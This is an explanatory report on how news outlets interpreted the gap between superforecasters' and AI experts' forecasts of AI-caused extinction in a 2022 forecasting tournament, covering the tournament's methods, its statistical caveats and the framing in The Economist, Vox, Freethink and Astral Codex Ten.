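# How the press reported the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on extinction risk

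## The 2022 tournament and the numbers it produced

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a study in which 169 people forecast the chances of global disasters, human extinction among them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group with the psychologist Philip Tetlock as its chief scientist, ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. About half of the participants were superforecasters: people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions that events later settled, and usually without special knowledge of the subject. The rest were experts on particular dangers, including artificial intelligence (AI). When FRI asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median AI expert answered 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. (The median is the middle answer of a group: half of its members gave a higher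 number and half a lower one.)

Newspapers, magazines and newsletters have reported this gap, or later versions of it, ever since. Their writers worked from much the same figures but told readers quite different things. Knowing what the forecasters did and what their figures measure helps in judging any one story.

### Where superforecasters come from

For about two decades, Tetlock collected predictions from professional political analysts and later compared the predictions with events. On average the experts did little better than chance, and they often did worse than crude rules such as "nothing will change". His results left open whether anyone did better and how to find such people.

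In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the United States intelligence agencies, began a forecasting competition between research teams. Its questions ranged from events in the East China Sea to changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. According to the paper *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), a team won by being the quickest to move its probabilities towards zero for things that did not happen and towards one for things that did, without making too many confident mistakes.

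The competition used the original Brier score, which AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes. The rule compares the probability on each possible answer with what happened (one for the answer that came true, zero for the others), squares each difference and adds the squares. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who put 80% on an event scored 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 if it happened and 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 if it did not. A forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known, which is a serious problem for questions about 2100.

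The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. They recruited thousands of volunteers online; 83% were men, 74% were US citizens, and the average age was forty. The project's best methods for combining the volunteers' answers gave probabilities on the correct side of 50% (above it for things that happened, below it for things that did not) in 86.2% of all daily forecasts. According to *Forecasting tournaments*, those methods beat the other teams by 40% and the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60%.

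Each year the project named the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them together in teams for the following year. They earned the title by their scores on questions about things like foreign elections, the price of gold or protests. Most of those questions had an answer within a year or so.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, explained the tournament in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He and Tetlock applied for funding in the summer of 2021. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his own odds for each threat to humanity. Many people cited the table, though it gave only one person's judgement. After Covid-19 began, many people also claimed to have seen a pandemic coming.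 Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic record of what a large group believed in advance about such risks, so they set out to create one.

Published accounts differ on how many of the 169 participants were superforecasters and how many were experts. A post that FRI wrote with Bridget Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while some of FRI's other posts reverse the two figures. FRI's full report confirms the first split by listing 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate. Because only 32 were AI experts, the 3% in so many later stories is the median answer of at most 32 people.

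FRI recruited experts by contacting organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Karger called the experts a convenience sample, meaning people who happened to be willing to spend four months on the exercise, and did not claim that they represented AI experts in general.

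FRI spent about six months on definitions before anyone forecast anything. Earlier writing on "AI risk", Karger said, covered everything from people finding AI annoying to the end of the species, and nobody can compare forecasts of such different things. The tournament used two main outcomes:

- A catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. At the population of 2022 that is about 800 million people.
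- Extinction is an event that leaves about 5,000 people or fewer alive.

If AI systems took permanent control but left nearly everyone alive, that would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction under the tournament's definitions. This complicates comparisons with p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity. People often state a p(doom) with no date or definition, and some include loss of control as well as death.

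Every participant had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe from AI, nuclear war, engineered and natural pathogens and other sources, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. Participants then worked through four stages on an online platform.

1. Each participant forecast alone, before seeing anybody else's numbers.
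2. FRI formed teams of like with like, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and the members revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and had a last chance to update.

Participants gave written reasons for their forecasts at every stage, more than five million words in all by Karger's estimate. Nobody took part in the whole argument. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, was aware of only a small fraction of the other participants, according to his recollections in *The Extinction Tournament*, Astral Codex Ten's newsletter post on the results.

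Because forecasts about 2100 could not be scored for decades, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tied its accuracy prizes to the shorter-run questions. It set money aside for these bonuses and promised to pay them in 2024 and 2030. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later scored 38 of these questions. FRI also gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

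A bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate participants, so for the long-run questions FRI used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. FRI paid them for coming close to those groups' answers, which they could not see. The idea is that guessing a careful group's view requires careful thought. Karger and his colleagues had tested the method on short-run questions with 1,500 members of the public. One group of 500 gave forecasts without a performance bonus, 500 earned money for accuracy, and 500 earned money for matching a panel of superforecasters. The two groups with bonuses did about equally well, and both did better than the group without one.

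That is decent evidence for questions that will be answered soon, but whether it carries over to 2100 is unknown. In any case, FRI's report mostly presents beliefs that participants gave without being paid for accuracy, and the headline medians come from those beliefs.

Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and FRI published the forecasts in July 2023. So the first journalists to write about the numbers were reporting beliefs that predated ChatGPT, which had since made AI a daily news subject.

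### The medians

The table gives the final medians for 2100. The last two columns are simple arithmetic on the other two.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% | about 8 to 1 | 2.6 points |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% | about 6 to 1 | 9.9 points |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% (experts in all fields) | 1% | 6 to 1 | 5 points |
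| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% (experts in all fields) | 9% | about 2 to 1 | 11 points |

The size of the disagreement depends on which risk is compared and whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The experts' figure for AI extinction is eight times the superforecasters', but the two are less than three percentage points apart. For catastrophe from any cause, the ratio is small but the gap in points is the largest in the table. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the right measure depends on the use. Someone who multiplies the probability of AI extinction by its cost will get an answer about eight times larger with the experts' figure than with the superforecasters'. Someone who wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe under 5% will find that the superforecasters think it is already below that level and the AI experts do not.

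The rows also come from different groups of experts. The 3% comes from the AI experts and the 6% from experts of every kind, so a writer who quotes 6% as the experts' figure for AI is using the figure for all causes. The mistake is easy to make because 6% was also the AI experts' median for AI extinction before the discussions.

The superforecasters' final median probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, but the highest first-stage answer from a superforecaster was 21.9%. A story that uses the median to report what "superforecasters believe" gives the middle forecast and doesn't show how widely the individual forecasts varied.

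Experts and superforecasters both estimated the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. For nuclear extinction, the nuclear experts gave 0.5% and the superforecasters 0.07%, a ratio close to the one for AI. Karger took the agreement on natural causes as a sign that something more specific than general pessimism separates the groups on AI. Natural disasters are also the only risk on the list with a geological record of past events to count.

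Both groups also rated AI the most likely single source of extinction, though the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13%. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each, before and after the tournament, which suggests that the superforecasters did not consider a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI negligible.

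Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rarely persuaded one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) listed among the main results that few participants changed their minds, even the most active ones and despite financial incentives. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, likewise concluded that neither side materially changed the other's views.

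Forecasts moved most on the AI extinction question. AI experts went from 6% in the first, private round to 3% at the end, and superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, and the experts' figure fell from twelve times the superforecasters' to eight times. Karger was reluctant to attribute the change to the debate. News during those months may have changed people's forecasts, and the usual significance test assumes that forecasts are independent, but these forecasters had been arguing with each other. Many experts also left before the end. A reader who commented on FRI's announcement cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The experts' first and last medians may therefore come from somewhat different groups of people.

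Some of the arguments were poor. Karger, who read along as an administrator, recalled exchanges in which an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and neither changed their mind. In other exchanges, one side persuaded the other to change its forecast by pointing out a fact it had overlooked.

### Three readings of one gap

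A writer who reports the 3% and 0.38% figures still has to tell the reader how to interpret them. This report names three common interpretations and illustrates them with invented headlines.

A writer who reads the gap as a sign that the risk is overstated would treat the superforecasters as the better judges and their figure as a correction to the experts' figure. The headline would be "Star forecasters pour cold water on AI doom". The writer would have to assume that skill on one-year questions carries over to a question about 2100, and that knowledge of AI adds little or even misleads.

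One reading of the gap is that neither group knows the answer, as in "Will AI wipe us out? Don't ask the forecasters". On this view, neither number deserves much trust, because two serious groups studied the same question for four months and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight. This reading is more modest, but it tends to leave out what the groups agree on, such as giving AI the largest share of any extra money.

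In the puzzle reading, both numbers stand and the question is why they differ: "They argued about AI all summer. Why did nobody budge?" Karger and colleagues take this approach. They argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners do, but less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will prove them wrong.

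A story can lead readers to one of these conclusions without stating it, depending largely on which group's number comes first and whether the other group's number appears. A writer who quotes only the 0.38% figure implies that the risk is overstated.

The following sections cover two kinds of stories and columns. Some report the gap itself, from the 2022 tournament or from FRI's later work, which includes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Others appeared after July 2023, once the gap was public, and give odds of extinction from AI, usually one insider's p(doom). They are included because a reader who sees only one person's 10% or 20% won't learn from the story that a group with a strong forecasting record put the figure below 1%, or that a group of AI experts put it at 3%. The set consists of the main stories, not a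 random sample, so it can show how writers handled the numbers but not how often the press as a whole preferred one reading to another.

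## What the gap can and cannot show

A journalist cannot tell from the two medians which of the three readings is right. The claim that the risk is overstated needs evidence that skill at short-term forecasting carries over to forecasts about 2100. "Nobody knows" is fair if the groups are far apart because both are guessing, but less fair if they disagree about something specific, such as how quickly AI will change the economy. Anyone who calls the gap a puzzle should have evidence about its causes. The tournament produced some evidence on each point, and several reasons to be careful with the medians themselves.

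### Does short-term skill last until 2100?

The superforecasters earned their title on short-term questions, and they also have little track record on unlikely events. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions where the true chance lies between 20% and 80%. Both groups put the chance of extinction from AI far below that range.

Karger pointed out that if researchers ask people about a set of one-in-a-billion events, almost certainly none of them will happen, and nobody will find out whether the person who answered 1% had a worse sense of the odds than the person who answered one in a million. The same problem affects the AI experts' median forecast of 3% and the superforecasters' of 0.38%. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, the experts' forecast will have a Brier score of 0.0018 and the superforecasters' 0.00003, both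 close to perfect on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). There is only one question like this, and telling the two forecasts apart would take hundreds. About 3 in 100 of those should resolve yes if the experts are right, and about 1 in 263 if the superforecasters are.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) planned to test whether forecasting skill carries over to longer-run questions. When it announced the results, it promised to compare participants' accuracy on questions closing in 2024, 2030 and 2050, and expected to do so "in the coming decades". Short-run accuracy therefore cannot be compared with medium-run accuracy until eight years after the forecasts, or with accuracy on the 2050 questions until twenty-eight years after them. When FRI scored the first 38 questions in 2025, it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how high they put the long-run risks.

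None of this shows that the superforecasters are wrong. Karger said that one might trust them until something better comes along, because they have a track record. But he also said that they earned it in fairly ordinary times, and that if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it, the experts may be the better guides. FRI will need many years to test which argument is right.

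### Who the AI experts were

The experts' figure could also be too high simply because FRI recruited unusually worried experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI, reports that the medians for AI extinction come from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. The median of 29 answers is the fifteenth highest, so adding a handful of experts who were all worried or all relaxed could have moved it.

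About 42% of the experts FRI accepted, across all fields, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them treat extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Karger accepted the criticism, calling the recruitment "somewhat ad hoc" and saying the experts were perhaps younger than the people readers imagine when they see the word "expert". He preferred the method of Katja Grace at AI Impacts, who surveys everyone on a list of people who have published computer science papers. Many don't answer, but readers at least know which population the answers come from.

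A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected a selection bias. Superforecasters already enjoy forecasting tournaments, but an expert willing to spend months debating extinction risk with strangers is probably more open than most to strange ideas. The commenter suggested recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group, to show how much of the experts' 3% estimate comes from the kind of person who volunteers.

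Selection may also have worked in the opposite direction. Karger said the most alarmed experts may have declined to join the tournament because they would rather spend the time reducing the danger. He did not worry much about this, since his experts' figures were close to those in earlier surveys. He had more direct evidence of selection among the superforecasters, three of whom told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks. If many others felt the same way, the 0.38% is higher than superforecasters in general would estimate.

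### Paying for answers that nobody can check

On the long-run questions, FRI paid participants for predicting other people's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. In both groups, the people who predicted these answers best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction.

Among the top fifth of scorers at predicting other people's answers, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five experts, according to Hadshar. These five experts had a lower median than the superforecasters as a whole. For an AI catastrophe, the top-scoring superforecasters gave a median of 1.82% and the top-scoring experts 3%, against 2.13% and 12% for the full groups.

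This is the tournament's best evidence that the experts' 3% is too high, but it is weak. Five people is a very small sample. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may just know each other's habits. Also, nobody has tested reciprocal scoring over decades.

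Another explanation may be that people often assume others think roughly as they do. When the typical answer is low, someone whose own answer is 0.5% will guess it fairly well without special insight, while someone whose own answer is 25% will guess badly. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. That may be a sign of poor judgement in general, but someone can misjudge a group's opinions and still be right about AI.

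### How the form of the question changed the answer

FRI also asked several hundred members of the public the extinction questions through the survey site Prolific. Their median estimates were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'. Karger's first thought was that FRI might as well have asked random people on the internet instead of specialists.

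FRI then went back to the same people and showed them eight or ten events whose low probabilities are known. Their median for AI extinction fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, and their median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. By comparison, the gap between AI experts and superforecasters is a factor of eight.

The new numbers are not necessarily better. In a follow-up, FRI removed the least likely events from the list and found that several people chose the lowest number offered. Karger said they may have had no feel for very small probabilities, or may only have wanted to say that the risk was very low. Some readers of the announcement thought the examples had led people to give lower answers. Others blamed the switch from percentages to odds, since people mostly see odds such as "one in a million" when they read about lotteries.

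Examples can also improve an answer. Karger asked Rodriguez, his interviewer, how likely an American was to die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure for stings is around 1 in 50,000. He did not claim that examples help on average, a question FRI was still studying.

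An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), commenting in a personal capacity under its announcement, thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most experts arrived with settled views and superforecasters are more comfortable with probabilities than the public. The reader who had raised the point answered that a much smaller effect would still matter. If asking in odds lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% a thousandfold and the experts' 3% ten-thousandfold, the medians would be 0.00038% and 0.0003%, and the gap would be gone. This is hypothetical, but when Karger gave his interview in 2024, FRI had not yet shown the list of examples to either group, so nobody knew how far their answers would move.

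These results make a good case for "nobody knows", at least about the exact figure. The same uncertainty applies to single estimates. Karger recalled a New York Times podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. As he paraphrased it, she said that she had to be an optimist, and then put the chance at about 15%, which is five times the AI experts' median.

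### Guesswork, or a disagreement with a name

Uncertainty about the exact figure does not explain why one group's estimates are consistently higher than the other's. If both groups were guessing, their differences would probably show little pattern, but there is a clear one.

The groups were fairly close on what AI will be able to do. The AI experts expected an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. The AI experts expected an AI system to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But the AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters put the chance at 2% to 3%. Karger saw this as a key to the disagreement about risk. Someone can believe that AI will become very capable and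 still expect society to adopt it gradually and under regulation.

The written arguments suggest the same thing. Worried participants expected faster progress, thought it would be harder to make AI systems pursue human aims, and expected people to keep handing work to them. The others expected progress to slow or regulators to step in. Several teams also argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely hard, because millions live in remote places that an AI system would have little reason to search. That argument can explain only a small part of the gap. It doesn't apply to a catastrophe, which requires the deaths of only 10% of humanity, and the experts' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was still about six times the superforecasters'.

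Timing might account for more of the gap, though the evidence is shaky. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 6%. For 2200 the figures were 3% and 7%, so the ratio fell from six to a little over two. Hadshar treats these as forecasts of extinction from AI, but the question did not specify a cause. The 1% and 6% are also exactly the medians that superforecasters and experts across all fields had given for extinction from any cause, so some participants may have answered that earlier question again.

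Part of the disagreement may have little to do with AI. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. Karger suspected that this pattern reflected an underlying belief about how fragile the world is, but said he could not distinguish that from plain optimism and pessimism. He also thought some people might have good reason to link the risks, because they expect AI to make biological or nuclear disasters more likely.

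A writer can say that nobody knows the probability, but not that the two groups differ for no identifiable reason. The disagreement is frustrating because it mainly concerns the second half of the century. FRI found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the least worried third made similar short-run forecasts.

### Were the debates good enough?

The lack of persuasion is puzzling only if participants had a real chance to persuade each other, and some thought they had not. One, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, wrote that a single pandemic forecast had taken about 90 minutes and that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details. They found their team-mates' notes often hasty and hard to read, said the team felt like "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", and thought groups of three to five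 would have been better. Another participant could not remember ever changing their mind in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls throughout the tournament.

Karger had heard such complaints and partly agreed. He had read some very good exchanges and others that sounded like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand", and could not say how common each kind was. But he thought critics could say of any study that the participants should have spent more time on it, and as far as he knew, no earlier study of these risks had got as much work out of experts and superforecasters. He said that next time he would ask fewer questions and give the arguments more structure.

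He took the uneven dropout more seriously, since the tournament may understate how far people would have moved if everyone had stayed. He worried less about the final medians, because the people who stayed hardly changed their minds and he thought those who left would not have changed theirs much either. His view of those who left is only an impression, since FRI has no final forecasts from them.

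If poor debate were the main cause of the gap, better debate should narrow it. FRI later tried this in a study that Vox reported in 2024, with a smaller group that spent far longer on AI alone.

Karger and colleagues' explanation for the gap is that people look for confirmation when no result will embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The pattern fits this explanation, but it would also fit people with a sound argument, since somebody who thinks AI will become dangerous around 2050 has no reason to expect anything unusual by 2024. The tournament results are therefore consistent with several plausible causes of the gap, but they don't show how much each contributes.

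### One result, seven accurate sentences

Even when a writer knows all this, the wording can decide how readers interpret the numbers before the argument starts. Every entry in the middle column below is accurate for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The calculations use only the two medians and a world population of 8 billion.

| Way of reporting | What a writer could print | What a reader may conclude |
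|---|---|---|
| Ratio | AI experts rate the risk eight times as high as superforecasters do | The two groups are very far apart |
| Difference | The two groups are 2.6 percentage points apart | They more or less agree |
| Odds | Experts say 1 in 33, superforecasters 1 in 263 | Both groups see a real danger |
| Chance of escape | Both groups put the chance that AI won't wipe us out at 97% or more | There is little to worry about |
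| Simple average | The average of the two groups' estimates is 1.7% | There is one agreed figure |
| Geometric mean of the odds | The combined estimate is about 1.1% | There is one agreed figure, and it is lower |
| Expected deaths | The estimates amount to 30 million or 240 million deaths on average | Either figure is terrible |

The simple average of the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 1.69%. To get the geometric mean, one first turns each probability into odds by dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it doesn't, which gives 0.0309 for the experts and 0.0038 for the superforecasters. The square root of their product is 0.0109, which is a probability of about 1.07%. The experts' figure is about 2.8 times this result, which is about 2.8 times the superforecasters' figure.

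The simple average and the geometric mean behave very differently when one group gives a tiny number. If the superforecasters had said one in a million, the simple average would fall only from 1.7% to 1.5%, because the experts' 3% would still supply nearly all of it. The geometric mean would drop to about 0.018%, or 1 in 5,700. Someone who thinks the difference between 0.38% and one in a million is meaningful will prefer the geometric mean, but the experiment with the public makes it hard to be sure that the difference is meaningful.

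Both averages also give the two groups equal weight, though one had 88 members and the other 29. Weighting each median by the size of its group gives 1.0%. Karger was wary of all such compromises because they imply that the truth lies somewhere between the two groups, when both could be too high or too low. He preferred that people run their calculations with each group's figure. Matt Clancy, who had used the forecasts to study whether scientific research does more good than harm, found that his results depended heavily on whose number he chose. Karger considered this useful because it showed Clancy how uncertain to be.

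A newspaper story has room to print both medians, along with the date and the definition of extinction. A reader can work out every row of the table from those, but cannot work out either median from "eight times" or "1.7%" alone.

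## The first reports: The Economist, Freethink and Astral Codex Ten

The Economist and Vox had both published stories about the tournament by 10 July 2023, just after the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) released the results. Karger (2023) had already asked, in the tournament's full report, *Forecasting existential risks*, why neither group changed its estimates of AI extinction risk after seeing how different the other's were. He called this the most pressing practical question, and the groups' failure to converge after months of debate the most puzzling scientific one. The early stories differ mostly in how much of this puzzle they conveyed to readers.

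### "More optimistic" in The Economist

The Economist ran its article under the headline "What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?", and its editors called the superforecasters "more optimistic" in the subheading. Digital Watch's short digest of the article, *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, quotes the passage with the medians. The passage first gives the superforecasters' figures, a 2.1% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI and a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of the century, and then, "by contrast", the AI experts' figures of 12% and 3%.

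That passage includes both groups, both outcomes and the deadline, which is more than most later stories include. The writer made one small mistake by attributing the 0.38% to "the median superforecaster" but the 3% simply to "AI experts", as if they had agreed on it, when it was also a median.

The word "optimistic" is more of a problem. It is true as a comparison, since 0.38% is lower than 3%, but readers can't tell from it that the superforecasters thought AI was the most likely single cause of human extinction. It also makes the difference sound like one of temperament, which was only one of the explanations Karger considered. Digital Watch kept the word in its headline but wrote in the text that the experts "tended to be more pessimistic". Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ in which group sounds unusual.

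According to Digital Watch's summary, The Economist gave several reasons for the gap. Superforecasters accepted that AI could be a "force multiplier" for other dangers, for example by helping somebody build a weapon, but were less sure about the dangers specific to AI. The groups also disagreed about how society would respond to AI, and about how far human intelligence limits what people can do about such risks.

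Uncertainty alone does not explain a low number, since someone who had no idea whether AI would kill everyone could just as well answer 10% or 30%. It leads to 0.38% only for people who start by assuming that such things don't happen and wait for evidence that they do. The explanation therefore leaves open why the superforecasters started so low and the experts did not.

Some people will have seen only a link to the article. The Center for AI Safety, a group that works to reduce risks from AI, lists *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* (2023) on its website with only the headline, the date and a button. Penn Today, the news site of Tetlock's university, uses the same headline and adds one sentence, that Tetlock had co-published a paper that "forecasted the probability of an Armageddon caused by artificial intelligence". People who read only these listings would not learn either group's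 number, that the two groups had disagreed, or that the paper also dealt with nuclear war and disease.

### Vox doubts both groups

Dylan Matthews of Vox covered the same story with much more doubt about the exercise. In *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast*, Matthews (2023) began by warning that nobody can predict the future perfectly and that even beating a magic eight ball is extremely hard. He introduced Tetlock's finding that the best forecasters can outdo subject experts in some circumstances. He then gave the experts' estimates, 6% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 20% for catastrophe, followed by the superforecasters' 1% and 9%.

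Matthews called these "astonishingly large risks" and looked for everyday comparisons. He wrote that, on the experts' figure of 6%, humanity is less likely to reach 2100 than a man with prostate cancer is to live another five years. This makes the figure vivid, but it compares a risk over more than 75 years with one over five. Later he asked whether a catastrophe is really more likely than dying on the first pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a chance of about 17%. The experts' 20% is above that, but the superforecasters' 9% is about half of it.

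For extinction from AI, Matthews gave 3% for the AI experts and 2% for experts on other risks but, oddly, left out the superforecasters' 0.38%. With all three numbers, a reader could have seen that knowledge of AI explains rather little of the gap. The AI experts' median is one and a half times that of the nuclear, climate, biological and general experts, whose median is about five times the superforecasters'. Specialists in nuclear weapons stood out much more on their own subject, at 0.55% against 0.19% for other experts. The other experts may have deferred to the AI experts, whom they debated in the same teams, but it is still hard to attribute the 3% simply to understanding the technology.

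On AI, Matthews reported a bigger gap, between different groups. FRI had pooled the experts and superforecasters and compared the third most worried about AI with the third least worried. The median forecast was 11% among the most worried and 0.115% among the least worried, about a hundred times lower. Because FRI chose these groups by how worried their members were, some gap was certain, and the hundredfold ratio isn't comparable with the eightfold one between AI experts and superforecasters.

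The grouping did help Matthews explain the disagreement. Sceptics regarded an AI catastrophe as an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Worried participants expected a more intelligent species or civilisation to overpower its competitors, so they thought the sceptics had to show that AI is safe. Each side put the burden of proof on the other, so without decisive evidence each could think it had the better case. This explanation fits the superforecasters' low starting point better than The Economist's "more uncertain" does. Karger also told Matthews that some worried participants had explicitly deferred to Toby Ord and to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written on the dangers of AI.

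Matthews then listed reasons not to trust the forecasts. One was the doubt about long-range forecasting skill. Another, which few other writers raised, was that the superforecasters had earned their title in tournaments between 2011 and 2015, and their abilities might have declined since. FRI conceded that strategies that worked in those years might work less well at other times.

Matthews, who identifies as an effective altruist, also worried about groupthink. He mistakenly wrote that 42% of "respondents" had been to an effective altruism meetup, but that figure is for the experts alone, and far fewer superforecasters had. If there was a bubble, it was a reason to doubt the experts' higher estimate in particular, but his readers would take it as a reason to doubt everyone's.

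His next argument came from the economists and researchers Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish. If big investors expected human-level AI soon, they would also expect to be much richer soon and would have less reason to save, so companies and governments would have to pay higher interest to attract savings. Interest rates were not unusually high, so markets, where traders stand to gain or lose billions, apparently did not expect human-level AI in the near future. Matthews pointed out that markets also failed to see the pandemic coming in December 2019. The argument is also limited because it is about when powerful AI will arrive, while the two groups differed mostly over what would happen afterwards. An investor who expected human-level AI in 2070 could hold either group's view of extinction without affecting bond prices in 2023.

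Matthews came closest to saying the risk is overstated when he predicted that estimates of AI risk would fall. He noted that people know less about AI than about any other threat in the tournament, and thought that estimates of a danger fall as people learn more about it. The evidence for this is that participants gave lower odds to better-understood threats, such as natural pathogens. But those threats may simply be smaller, and a comparison between threats doesn't show that the odds for one threat fall over time.

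After a page of doubts about both groups, Matthews ends the story with Karger, who hoped to learn whether people who were accurate about 2024 would also be accurate about 2030. That test might one day show which group to trust. Matthews's overall reading is "nobody knows", with a lean towards the lower numbers.

### Freethink and the forecasters' record

The online magazine Freethink published an explainer on the tournament, and the website Big Think also ran the article. The writer gave both medians and spent much of the piece on how superforecasters have beaten experts at prediction. The explainer ended with FRI's advice that readers decide for themselves.

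The piece ends neutrally, but its structure favours the superforecasters. Its advice to "decide for yourself" follows a long explanation of why they deserve trust, so it sounds like an invitation to pick their lower number. To decide, readers would also need an equally full case for the experts, including arguments such as Karger's later point that people at the frontier may be better guides if AI is changing very quickly.

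The claim that superforecasters beat experts also oversimplifies the record. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a July 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, two commenters objected that the usual comparison does not put the two groups on equal terms. According to one of them, the commonly cited study combined the amateur forecasters' answers with the Good Judgment Project's algorithm, while the experts' answers came from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the forecast. That market had few trades, which made its prices less reliable. The commenter wrote that the two groups did about equally well when both used prediction markets.

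If the commenter is right, part of the superforecasters' famous advantage comes from the method of combining their answers. The 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both plain medians, so neither benefited from such an algorithm. The superforecasters still have their individual track records, which they earned on hundreds of checkable questions. But the commenter's point weakens the inference, which Freethink's middle section encourages, that because they beat the experts before, they are probably beating them here.

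### Scott Alexander asks whether he should change his mind

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, had a personal stake in the result, having previously put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. His post, *The Extinction Tournament*, was out by 25 July 2023, when it also appeared as a podcast episode. He opened by explaining that experts and good forecasters were supposed to converge once they were brought together and rewarded for being right, then reported that they hadn't.

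Alexander reported both medians, the superforecasters' 0.4% and the experts' 3%, but he was struck more by how low every figure in the tournament was. He compared them with his own 33% and with Ord's estimate of about 16% for extinction from all causes, a risk the superforecasters put at 1% and the experts at 6%. While other writers asked why the two groups were so far apart, Alexander also asked why both were so far from him, and went through the excuses he might have for ignoring them.

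Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten rejected the obvious explanation, that forecasters had bad incentives because nobody can collect a prize if the world ends. He rejected it because most of the prize money went to other things, such as persuasive arguments and guesses about what others would say. He also thought that at such low probabilities nobody would bother to distort an answer for a tiny gain.

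He also did not think the forecasters were stupid, since both groups gave sensible answers on questions with good historical data. He estimated that the record of natural plagues suggests a 20% chance of a very large one by 2100. Experts said 8% and superforecasters 4%, which he thought reasonable given modern medicine. The groups' estimates diverged on things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and dangerous AI.

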